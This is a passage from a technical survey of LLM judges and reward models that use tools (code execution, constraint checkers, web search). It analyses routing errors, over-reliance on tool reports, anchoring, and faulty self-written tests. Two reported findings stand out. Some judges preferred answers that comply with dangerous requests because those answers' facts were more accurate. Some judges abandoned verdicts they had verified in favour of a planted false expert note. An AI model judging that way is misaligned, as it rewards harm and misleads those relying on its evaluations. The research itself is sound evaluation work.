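In the product-description example, a veto on broken constraints picks the second answer whatever the value of λ. A veto removes the need to weigh the check's result against the judge's score, and a polished answer that fails the check is still rejected. It suits checks that are almost never wrong, such as a word count.

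A veto based on a less reliable check can create its own bias. Suppose a fact checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently, and a single rejected claim vetoes the answer. A fully correct answer with 10 claims then fails 18% of the time, and one with 40 claims fails 55% of the time. The veto therefore penalises longer answers, even if the judge is neutral about length. Scoring each answer by its share of supported claims would instead give both an average of 98%.

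A model that reads the report can in principle do better than either formula. It can discount a failed unit test that was itself faulty, or a factual slip that is trivial beside a dangerous recommendation. But its weighting is hard to inspect and may change when a developer rewords the prompt. The model also receives the two answers in some order, so position bias can return. Summing separately computed scores avoids that problem, though a check that compares the two answers directly, such as RewardAgent's factuality check, may still depend on their order.

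### When the router chooses badly

The Evaluation Agent recognises its target domains well. It fell back on the ordinary judge for only 0.2% of competition-level coding pairs, 0.3% of hard mathematics pairs and 2.2% of pairs of long factual answers. Findeis and colleagues also ran it on the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, where its tools should rarely help. It fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of those pairs. Agreement dropped by about 2 points at worst and rose slightly for the version built on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

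The loss looks small partly because the system sent only 26.1% of pairs to a tool. It returned the ordinary judge's verdict on the rest, so the whole loss must come from that 26.1%. A loss of 2 points overall means a loss of nearly 8 points on those pairs. On a dataset where the system sent more of the unsuitable pairs to tools, the loss could be considerably larger.

Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of these out-of-domain pairs on which the system used tools and gave the wrong verdict. It had chosen the wrong tool for 9 of them. In 18, including 6 of those 9, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. In the other 12 or so, the tools may have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and a wrong choice of tool explains only 3 of these. Better tool selection would help, but on most of the 30 pairs the judge needed some ability that neither it nor the tools had.

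The wrong choices often involved safety. When a prompt asks for something dangerous, the better answer is usually a refusal. The system sometimes ran the fact checker on such pairs and then preferred the answer that complied because its facts were more accurate. The form has an item on whether the text contains facts that a search could check, and accurate instructions for doing harm do. It has no item on whether factual accuracy is what separates the two answers. Nearly half of the 1,554 out-of-domain pairs came from safety datasets, so Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a tool that detects harmful prompts. They also advise activating each tool only in a narrow domain where it is very likely to help, since each extra tool adds another chance of misrouting a pair.

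Peng and colleagues measured routing errors more directly. They ran RewardAgent with its own router and then with only the check that suits each benchmark. In the second run, they used the factuality check for RM-Bench's chat questions and JudgeBench's knowledge questions, and the constraint check for IFBench, their own set of 444 pairs that test instruction following. The figures are percent agreement.

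| Model behind the checks | Benchmark | Own router | Suitable check only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | 73.1 | 76.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 68.2 | 70.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | IFBench | 75.5 | 77.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench | 66.4 | 79.5 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench | 52.9 | 73.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | IFBench | 66.9 | 68.5 | 1.6 |

The Llama version beat the GPT-4o mini version on both factual benchmarks when it ran only the suitable check, but fell far behind when its own router chose the checks. With that router, it scored 52.9% on JudgeBench, below the 55.5% of a simpler system in which Peng and colleagues replaced both checks with a plain score from the language model. An unnecessary check is harmful here because its score is added at full weight. If the constraint program finds an imaginary constraint in a history question, the resulting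 difference in the answers' constraint scores can easily exceed the difference in their preference scores.

These gains are an upper limit for a deployed system because the researchers knew which benchmark each prompt came from. A router handling mixed prompts doesn't have that information. Many real prompts also need two checks, such as a request for a 200-word biography, where both the length and the facts need checking.

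Even perfect routing cannot help when the system has no suitable tool. You et al. reran the Llama version of RewardAgent on all the domains of RM-Bench and JudgeBench, including mathematics and code, for which it has no dedicated check. It scored 64.9% on RM-Bench and 51.9% on JudgeBench. Three reward models that write out their reasoning but use no tools scored 70.4% to 73.9% on RM-Bench and 64.6% to 67.7% on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, though, RewardAgent beat all three. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

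### Letting the model choose for itself

A developer could skip the router and give the judge direct access to the tools. That did not help GPT-4o when Findeis and colleagues tried it, and with the longer judging prompt the model often broke the required output format. These failures were most common on the long factual answers and the out-of-domain pairs. If the developer drops unreadable verdicts from a training set and they cluster on one kind of prompt, the dataset will contain too few pairs of that kind.

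GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones handle tools far more fluently, but they may still choose poorly when to use them. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 500 requests, drawn from real chat logs, to describe people, places or other subjects. The models were answering rather than judging, but the decision about whether to search is the same. Each model ran without search, with compulsory search and with a free choice. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 with a free choice, when it searched on 32% of the requests. Using whichever of the first two settings scored better on each request would have given 0.94.

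That last figure overstates what good decisions could achieve. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so picking the better of two results includes gains from luck as well as from useful searches. Some of the other models clearly chose poorly. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when it had the choice and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when it had to search.

Searching more does not always help. For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the 350 answers with low or middling factual accuracy, but it made 32% of the 150 highly accurate answers worse. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish the need for a tool, meaning the model would do badly without it, from the tool's utility, meaning the change in score it brings. A tool cannot improve a verdict that is already right, but it can make it wrong. The Evaluation Agent's form covers only whether a tool suits the text, not whether the judge would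 get the pair wrong without it.

Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict need. For most of the six open models, the classifiers predicted need better than the models' own statements did. Utility was harder to predict because it depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. The judge itself can also be trained. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises systems such as the Evaluation Agent and RewardAgent for relying mainly on prompts instead of training the judge to decide when and how to call a tool.

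### Relying too much on the report

Even when the right tool runs, a judge may give its report too much weight. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with an incomplete record. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards, because the publisher keeps an exact index of which document replaced which. Each answer cited one document, and the judge had to decide whether the citation was valid on the date in the question.

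In one case, the answer cites RFC 6312, a July 2011 document about a new addressing system in mobile networks. RFC 6342, with the same title and abstract, replaced it a month later. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. In most conditions it also received one line from the record giving the cited document's status.

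When that line was correct, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replaced citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so 24 replaced documents appeared as "in force". They also included 48 correct answers that cite an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The record was correct for all 48. Each cell in the table gives the number of the 24 affected citations the judge caught, followed by the number of the 48 correct answers it wrongly flagged.

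| What the judge saw besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| The "in force" line, labelled an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| The "in force" line, with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

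Every judge missed replaced documents that it could catch, or had a better chance of catching, from the texts alone. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" line, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem. A program that looked up each document in the damaged record would have caught none of the 24, so Gemini and Gemma did almost no better than a lookup on these citations. Catches also fell with "no replacement recorded", which was true, so the result does not depend on a false statement. With a second random set of deletions, all four judges again lost catches and gained none, although the two sets together cover only 36 different replacements.

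The warning led Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms. This is probably because it sent the judges back to the texts, where they seem to have relied on how similar the two documents looked. Every correct answer that they flagged without the record involved two documents with nearly identical titles. A replacement usually resembles the document it replaces, but an update often has the same title too.

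Shah and colleagues argue that a judge weighing the record against the texts would have had no reason to flag more correct answers after the warning, since the record was right about those. I think this goes a little too far. The judge couldn't tell which of the "in force" lines were right, so a warning about the whole record gave it a reason to doubt all of them. But an "in force" line was still useful evidence. The damaged record included one for every document in force and for only half of the replaced ones, so it should have prevented some false alarms. With the warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 raised exactly as many false alarms as they had without any record.

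This suggests that a tool report should list the items the tool checked instead of giving a general warning. The Evaluation Agent's fact checker could have a similar gap. Its report covers only the claims that a language model extracted from the answer. If the model misses a false claim, the report omits it, and the final call may treat a report with no errors marked as evidence that the whole answer is sound. No study here has tested whether listing the unchecked claims would help.

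Letting judges report disagreement helps some of them. When Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 affected citations, although it still never identified the document as replaced. Gemma reported a conflict for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. A developer using Gemini could send the reported conflicts to a person, but the other three judges would report few.

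A warning works less well against a misleading number. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt called the text a revision and included an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this prompt. Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. Calling the text a revision may have caused part of the drop.

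In closer tests on GPT-4.1, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its value. Neither telling the judge to disregard the score nor having it reason step by step reduced the overall effect. In a separate experiment with labelled company data, an earlier wrong label led judges to change 10.18% of their correct decisions to that label. Telling them to disregard it improved accuracy.

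A tool that reports "factuality: 3 out of 10" could have a similar effect, though those scores were presented as earlier verdicts on the text, not as a tool's findings. If the tool instead returns the passage that contradicts a claim, or the test that failed, the judge at least has something to compare with the answer. Judges do not follow every signal, however. Shah and colleagues cite research in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer they had been given.

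A developer can measure over-reliance by removing correct findings from a tool's output and comparing the judge's verdicts on the affected items with its verdicts on them without the tool. The test should also include correct answers, because a judge that has learned to distrust the tool will catch more errors and flag more correct answers as wrong. Shah and colleagues have released the code for their version, which needs about 1,200 calls per judge.

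## Checking code, arithmetic and format by running programs

A computer runs a checking program exactly, but a language model has usually just written that program, so the result is only as reliable as the program. Writing a good check is fairly easy for a word limit and much harder for a competition programming problem.

### Hard constraints

RewardAgent tests hard constraints in four steps:

1. A language model lists the hard constraints that the user's instruction states, such as "at least 300 words" or "no commas". The prompt tells it to leave out anything merely implied.
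2. For each constraint, a model writes a Python function that takes the answer as its only input and returns true or false.
3. The system runs the function. If it crashes, the model receives the code and the error message and writes a new version.
4. Each constraint counts 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's score is the average.

An example in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* shows why counting is better left to a program. A user wants a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Answer A is all in capitals and has 58 O's. Answer B has 60 O's but includes some lower-case words. Qwen3-8B, judging without tools, counted 23 O's in A and 20 in B. It found an O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and its line-by-line counts for A add up to 26, not 23. It also missed the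 lower-case words in B, and it chose B partly because it wrongly treated 20 as more than 23.

A judge of the same size that could run code wrote two short tests, `response.count('O')` and `response == response.upper()`, and correctly chose A. RewardAgent's averaging would score A at 1.0 and B at 0.5 on these two constraints.

The repair in step 3 catches only code that crashes, so a function that runs but tests the wrong thing is still accepted. Even a word count depends on how a word is defined. Splitting the text at spaces counts "state-of-the-art" as one word, while counting runs of letters makes it four. An answer close to its word limit can therefore pass under one rule and fail under the other.

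Peng and colleagues built IFBench to test how well a judge notices broken constraints. GPT-4o added three to five constraints to each of 444 short requests and wrote eight answers to each. Each pair has one answer that meets all the constraints and one that breaks at least one. Because GPT-4o wrote both, a judge's preference for one model's writing over another's cannot explain the results. The table gives percent agreement by the number of constraints that the worse answer breaks.

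| System | Three or more (47 pairs) | Two (133 pairs) | One (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, the reward model inside RewardAgent | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, judging alone | 70.2 | 59.4 | 51.9 |
| o3-mini, judging alone | 81.9 | 76.3 | 64.6 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 78.7 | 69.2 | 78.0 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 70.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 |

Almost all of the improvement over ArmoRM comes from the last column, where the GPT-4o mini version gained 18.5 points, or about 49 pairs. It gained only three or four pairs in each of the other two columns, where the Llama version did slightly worse than ArmoRM. Some constraints concern content or tone, which no program can check exactly, so even a perfect checker would leave some pairs to the reward model.

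To measure the checker's contribution, Peng and colleagues replaced it with a plain score from the language model. Agreement over all 444 pairs fell from 75.5% to 60.4% with GPT-4o mini and from 66.9% to 57.2% with Llama. ArmoRM alone averages 62.9%, so GPT-4o mini improved agreement through the programs it wrote, not through its own scores.

This is strong evidence that the checker improves accuracy. We can't conclude much from it about bias, because IFBench doesn't vary an irrelevant feature while holding quality fixed. A word limit does give the system a reason to reject an overlong answer that a judge with verbosity bias would score highly, but only when the user has set one.

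### Testing code that comes without tests

Preference pairs normally come without unit tests, so the judge has to write its own. In the Evaluation Agent, Findeis and colleagues present each program to OpenAI's code interpreter as a student's work. They prompt the model to think of unit tests, run them and decide whether the code is correct, then pass only its conclusion to the final judge.

A judge that runs code must also know what the output should be, which is harder. Software engineers call this the test-oracle problem. In one of the competition problems that Findeis and colleagues used, the program must find the smallest number, no lower than a given x, whose digits repeat with period k. The problem statement gives two examples with k = 2, where the answer is 1313 for x = 1234 and 353 for x = 353. A judge can run these first, but a wrong program may well pass both.

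If the model works out the expected answers for more tests without running code, it brings back the weakness that the tool was supposed to remedy. A safer method is to write a slow but simple program that tries every number from x upwards and stops at the first valid one. For x = 1999 and k = 2 it returns 2020, which makes a useful test because the program being judged has to carry a digit. Small tests like these still miss programs that are too slow for the 200,000-digit numbers this problem allows.

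A judge given two programs can also run both on the same inputs. Where the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and the model only has to judge those cases. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar earlier systems. One ranks programs by how their results agree on generated tests, and the other looks for inputs on which the candidates' outputs differ. Wrong expected outputs still caused errors in the second system.

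### When the tests are wrong

Usami and colleagues measured how often a model's own tests are misleading. Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b, wrote programs for short Python tasks from HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and at least three tests for each program. The researchers accepted a program if it passed its own tests and met basic requirements of form. They then compared these results with those from a much larger independent test suite. Each model made 128 attempts on each of two sets of tasks.

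Between 5% and 8% of the accepted programs failed the independent suite. The opposite error was more common. Per 128 attempts, the screen rejected 14 to 43 programs that passed the independent suite, or between an eighth and just over a third of the correct ones. Some of these rejections occurred because many tests tried to import the program from a file that did not exist. Once the researchers supplied the file, the range narrowed to 14 to 23.

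Many of the remaining rejections came from wrong tests. One task asks for the sum of the character codes of the capital letters in a string. A test for the string "woArBld" expected 213, but the capitals are A and B, whose codes add up to 131. The model had also added the code for a capital R, which isn't in the string. In another task, two sets of tests each contained two different answers to the same question, so no ordinary program could pass. For the first set of tasks, the researchers replaced 54 correct programs that had failed their own tests with the benchmark's reference solutions. The reference solutions failed the same tests in 53 cases.

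A model's test can also repeat the mistake in its program. One Qwen program counted 1.0 and 3.0 as odd integers, which the benchmark does not, and its test did the same. Passing that test shows only that the model was consistent. A judge testing somebody else's code is less likely to repeat the author's mistake, unless the two tend to misread problems in the same way.

Some faulty tests are easy to spot. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports that 10.0% of the unit tests that language models generated did not compile and 7.5% were empty placeholders. Another 9.7% failed when run, which is harder to interpret because either a wrong expected value in the test or a bug in the code could cause the failure. If a judge runs the same tests on both answers, both will often fail a test with a wrong expected value, so neither gains an advantage. The Evaluation Agent examines each answer separately,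 so a bad test may count against only one of them.

Ready-made test suites have faults too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) checked the 460 problems in the CoderEval benchmark before using it. The benchmark's own solution failed the tests for 59 of them. An empty function passed the tests for nine others, and a function that only returned a fixed value passed for 18 more. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human changes to open-source projects with model-written ones and found by manual inspection that code could pass a project's test suite and still be wrong.

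Writing tests without running them seems to be a poor substitute for running them. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases and then use them to judge Python programs. Its average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. It caught more wrong programs, but its acceptance of correct ones dropped from 79.7% to 63.8%. The test cases did make the judge less biased by superficial changes to the code, such as renamed variables. These changes moved its accuracy by about 4 points on average, compared with 5 points on correct programs and 8 on wrong ones without the test cases.

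### The APPS experiment

The largest gain from running code is on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Findeis and colleagues took the 310 competition-level problems that have a reference solution and sampled solutions from an early version of GPT-4 until they had a failing one for each problem. A judge sees both solutions and should pick the reference.

Judges without tools chose correctly in only 26% to 42% of pairs. GPT-4o with ArenaHard, the longer judging prompt described earlier, scored 38%, and the Evaluation Agent raised this to 72%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agent raised agreement from 31% to 71%. Used as training data, GPT-4o's labels would favour the failing program in 62% of pairs with ArenaHard alone and in 28% with code execution.

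A judge that guessed would get about half the pairs right, so guessing alone cannot explain scores this far below 50%. With 310 pairs, 38% is more than four standard errors below chance. Some feature of the failing programs led the judges to prefer them.

The rise to 72% could come entirely from better evidence, with this attraction as strong as before wherever the evidence was unclear. In the toy calculation from the first section, a judge settles a share k of the pairs on correctness and follows its bias with probability s on the rest. If the plain judge settled none of the APPS pairs, its 38% implies s = 0.62. A tool that settled 55% of them and left s unchanged would raise the result to 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.38, or 72%.

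### Self-preference or style

Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges' preference for the failing programs may be self-preference, since all the judges were OpenAI models and so was GPT-4, which wrote every failing program. The correct programs all came from the benchmark, and Findeis and colleagues note that they may differ slightly in style from GPT-4's. Authorship, style and correctness therefore vary together in this dataset.

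Self-preference may not explain most of the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote none of the programs, favoured GPT-4's failures at least as strongly as GPT-4o did under the ArenaHard prompt. Roytburg and colleagues, whose control the first section described, found that when a judge gets a question wrong, most of its apparent favouritism remains if another model supplies the wrong answer. The APPS problems are hard enough that these judges probably could not solve many of them. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 50% of wrong functions as correct, even though the problems were not competition-level.

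Style can change how a judge scores code. Moon and colleagues used only programs written by people and removed all comments before making changes. Replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings cut GPT-4o's detection of wrong Python programs from 63.1% to 55.4%. Adding eight functions that the program never calls cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's detection from 63.5% to 46.7%. Authorship stayed the same, so self-preference cannot explain these drops.

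It is less clear whether style had the same effect on APPS. In the one pair that Findeis and colleagues print, both programs are short and have no comments. The reference solution redefines Python's input function, a common speed trick among competitive programmers, while the GPT-4 program reads its input in the usual way. A judge might treat the trick as suspicious. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models tend to find fault with correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. This tendency would push agreement below 50% only if judges criticized the reference solutions more than the failing ones.

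The two explanations also overlap. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style as one of the factors behind self-preference, since a judge may favour its own family's code because of its style. A better experiment would add pairs in which GPT-4's program is correct and the human one is wrong. If the judges still chose GPT-4's program, their agreement would rise well above 50%, which would confirm a preference for the source. Rewriting GPT-4's programs in a competitor's style, without changing what they do, would then show how much of that preference depends on style. Until somebody runs these tests, the APPS result is good evidence of a bias but weak evidence of self-preference.

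### Arithmetic and word problems

Findeis and colleagues used a separate version of the code tool for mathematics because the ordinary one did not transfer well in early trials. The maths version's prompt gives the model the role of a maths tutor who writes and runs code to check an answer. The results depend heavily on which problems the judge is given.

For each of the 483 problems in RewardMATH, Findeis and colleagues paired the correct solution with one of nine incorrect ones, chosen at random. Adding the tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.4% to 92.8% with a short prompt, and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the ArenaHard prompt. As with the factual pairs described earlier, better instructions alone achieved much of the larger gain. The gain with the ArenaHard prompt amounts to about 22 pairs, and the figures with tools come from a single run.

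The hard mathematics set described earlier contains 116 school word problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o had failed. The judges with tools scored only about 56% on this set, and the plain ArenaHard judge did better than all of them. With so few pairs, 56% is within about 1.3 standard errors of guessing.

Each pair contains the reference answer and a wrong answer that GPT-4o wrote. This selection puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as the judge, because it has to reject its own reasoning on the problems where it is weakest. For a judge from another model family, these would be an ordinary set of word problems, so the 56% is weak evidence of how well code execution works for judges in general.

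The selection also tends to leave out the mistakes that a calculator would fix. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and brings in $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years pass before the owner starts earning money. GPT-4o answered 12. The reference answer is 13, because after 12 years the tree has only paid for itself. The arithmetic is right in both answers, so a judge that misreads the question in the same way would write a program that divides 90 by 7.5 and confirms the wrong answer.

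It is uncertain why the ArenaHard prompt did best. Some of GPT-4o's original failures were probably slips that it would not repeat, and a prompt that makes it solve the problem again gives it another chance to get it right. Such a prompt would help less where GPT-4o consistently misunderstands the question.

### Easy problems, where the tool mostly adds errors

Code execution lowered agreement by up to 9 points on the HumanEval pairs in RewardBench, where the GPT-4-class judges had scored above 97% without it. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code interpreter added noise. This is plausible, because Usami and colleagues found faulty tests on HumanEval tasks.

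A tool of constant quality can produce both this loss and the APPS gain. Let a be the judge's accuracy without the tool, f the share of its wrong verdicts that the tool fixes, and h the share of its right verdicts that the tool spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·h

In a hypothetical case, a tool corrects 60% of a judge's wrong verdicts (f = 0.6) and spoils 10% of its right ones (h = 0.1). A judge that is 38% accurate alone gains 33 percentage points, and one that is 97% accurate loses 8. The tool stops helping when the judge's accuracy alone, a, reaches f/(f + h), here about 86%. As judges improve, a tool therefore has to spoil a smaller share of right verdicts to remain worth using. A developer can estimate f and h from a few hundred labelled pairs and run the tool only on kinds of problem where the judge alone falls below the break-even point.

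### Newer judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the APPS comparison with judges from 2026. Current models would probably start far above 38%, since they solve much harder programming problems than GPT-4o could, and the formula suggests they would gain less. The closest later comparison is in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, which is mainly about training judges to use code but also tested untrained judges with and without a code interpreter. The figures are percent agreement on pairs.

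| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without → with code | Qwen3-8B, without → with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 75.0 → 84.0 | 58.4 → 60.8 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 85.5 → 87.5 | 80.2 → 85.2 |
| MBPP | Short programs | 86.5 → 85.2 | 57.8 → 54.3 |
| IFBench | Mixed hard and soft constraints | 69.3 → 68.5 | 61.3 → 52.5 |
| CodeJudgeBench | Harder programs | 66.5 → 66.3 | 60.8 → 54.9 |

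Code execution helped both judges with checkable instructions and mathematics, but not with programs. One likely reason is that an instruction such as "at least 40 O's" already contains the test, whereas the judge has to come up with its own test for a programming task.

How a judge uses code also matters. RewardAgent follows a fixed sequence of steps, and a version rebuilt on Qwen3 scored 67.0% on IFBench, compared with 52.5% for Qwen3-8B with no set procedure for running code. RewardAgent also includes ArmoRM, so the fixed steps may not explain the whole difference.

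The 2026 evidence concerns bias more than accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that cues in the prompt changed judges' verdicts on unchanged code, sometimes enough to alter the ranking of the models being tested. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist such cues when they can check the facts themselves. Its four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, could run code, query databases and inspect files when assessing AI agents' work on five sets of tasks.

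Each judge assessed every item three times on its own and three times with a false note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The researchers then compared the majority verdicts. Adding the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but failed the work because the note described it as incomplete.

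In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often on items where they took more steps. Harder items probably need more steps and leave more room for doubt, so this need not mean that investigating made the judges more suggestible.

A judge has some reason to give weight to an expert's opinion, so not every change was irrational. But a judge that has counted the rows itself has little reason to believe a note that contradicts the count. Verdicts changed less on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs with executable tests, than on harder-to-verify tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that verifiability explains the difference, though they did not measure it directly. All the judges had tools, so the experiment shows that judges can have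 this bias even with access to evidence, but not whether the tools reduced it.

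## Checking factual claims by search

Unlike a unit test, which passes or fails, a web search returns text that a language model must interpret, and that model is often also the judge. It may write a poor query, get irrelevant pages back, or misread the results.

### Checking every claim

The Evaluation Agent's fact checker builds on SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 for scoring long factual answers one at a time. Findeis and colleagues adapted it for pairs. It handles each answer in four steps:

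1. A language model breaks the answer into separate facts and leaves out anything that a web search could not verify.
2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "The final design included nine stories" becomes something like "The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa included nine stories".
3. The model runs up to three searches on each fact, reads the results, writes a short justification and marks the fact true or false.
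4. The final call receives the resulting ticks and crosses for both answers.

Step 2 is necessary because a search for "nine stories" alone could return pages about any building. But the step can also introduce errors. For example, the Pisa answer mentions wars "which delayed its completion until 1372". If the model takes "its" to mean the cathedral next door, the search will check a claim that isn't in the answer.

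Step 3 gives the model no option to mark search results as inconclusive, so a true but obscure fact may get a cross because the search found nothing about it.

The original SAFE also checks whether each fact is relevant to the question. Findeis and colleagues dropped this check because they consider the truth of every fact relevant when comparing two answers, and they left the weighting of facts to the final model call. This could reward padding, because a final model that simply counted the facts marked true would favour an answer that adds "Pisa is in Italy". Their experiments do not measure this effect.

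### Checking only the contradictions

If two answers contain 20 claims each, checking every claim takes at least 40 searches and as many as 120. Peng and colleagues considered this impractical for scoring answers in bulk, so RewardAgent checks only the points on which the two answers disagree. A language model reads both answers and identifies the most significant contradiction or contradictions. It writes one query for each, gathers evidence, and uses that evidence to score both answers for factual accuracy. For the Pisa pair, a single query about the number of storeys might be enough.

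RewardAgent saves money by checking only the points on which two answers contradict each other. Little is lost, because an error that both answers share gives no reason to prefer either. But if one answer invents a detail on a point that the other never mentions, there is no contradiction, and RewardAgent may not check the detail. Longer answers contain more of these unmatched claims, so RewardAgent is more likely to miss invented padding than a method that checks every claim.

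### The LongFact experiment

The 100 prompts in the planted-error experiment described earlier came from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote both answers to each prompt, usually five or eight sentences long. Findeis and colleagues planted the errors by changing details such as a number, a name or a date, without changing the style.

The system with tools scored 81% with the short judging prompt and 80% with the longer one. These are almost the same measurement, because Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs for both, so the scores can differ only on the few pairs where the system fell back on the ordinary judge. The experiment therefore compares one tool-using system with two baselines, which scored 63% and 78%.

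The search probably added so little to the better baseline because GPT-4o could already recall most of the facts. The longer prompt requires the judge to write its own answer first, so it recalls relevant facts before it compares the two texts.

Three human annotators also judged every pair. They agreed with the labels 76.8% of the time on average, excluding the 18% of their verdicts that were ties. Their agreement falls to about 72% if a tie counts as half right, and to 63% if it counts as wrong. The Evaluation Agent always has to name a winner, so 72% is probably the fairest comparison. The annotators were not experts, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that time pressure and fatigue limited their performance.

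The fact checker also brought small gains on 400 pairs of very short answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. One of the questions is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The judges were already close to the maximum on these pairs without the fact checker.

Neither dataset can show whether the search reduced a bias. In each LongFact pair, the two answers have the same style and nearly the same length, so a preference for long or polished answers would hardly affect which one the judge chooses.

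### Style bias on RM-Bench

RM-Bench does vary style. On its chat questions, ArmoRM, the reward model inside RewardAgent, is right on 76.7% of the normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, but on only 34.6% of the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini is right on 86.0% of the normal pairs and 60.2% of the hard ones, which narrows the gap between them from 42.1 points to 25.8. This fits the argument in *OpenReward* (2025) that a reward model with access to evidence can rely on it instead of on fluency, structure or verbosity.

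The gap shrinks by 39% when measured in percentage points, but only by about a quarter, from 1.83 to 1.40, when measured in log-odds, the scale behind the logistic formula for reward models. The percentage-point figure overstates the change because gaps measured that way tend to narrow as both scores approach 100%, which log-odds account for.

Nor does the smaller gap mean that ArmoRM's own bias has changed, since its score enters RewardAgent's sum exactly as before.

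By default, RewardAgent's language model writes the "evidence" from memory instead of searching the web. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that used Google results. The figures are percent agreement, except for the gap, which is in points.

| System | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | Gap | JudgeBench knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 42.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5 | 15.0 | 45.5 | 51.9 |
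| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini, from memory | 86.0 | 60.2 | 25.8 | 68.2 |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini, with search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 24.5 | 60.7 |
| RewardAgent, Llama 3 8B, from memory | 79.3 | 53.5 | 25.8 | 52.9 |
| RewardAgent, Llama 3 8B, with search | 76.0 | 49.9 | 26.1 | 55.2 |

With GPT-4o mini, search cut the JudgeBench score from 68.2% to 60.7% and slightly lowered both RM-Bench scores. With Llama 3 8B, a weaker model that presumably knows less, search raised the JudgeBench score by 2.3 points but lowered both RM-Bench scores by more than 3 points.

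The 7.5-point drop on JudgeBench is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The knowledge questions are only part of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, so the drop amounts to fewer than 26 pairs. Search also changed scores on IFBench, which tests constraints such as word limits and should hardly depend on search. Agreement rose from 69.2% to 80.5% on the 133 pairs whose worse answer breaks two constraints, but fell from 78.7% to 68.1% on the 47 pairs where it breaks three or more. If scores can move that much for reasons unrelated to facts, the results support the conclusion that search did not help GPT-4o mini, but they are not firm evidence that it did harm.

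### Evidence or procedure

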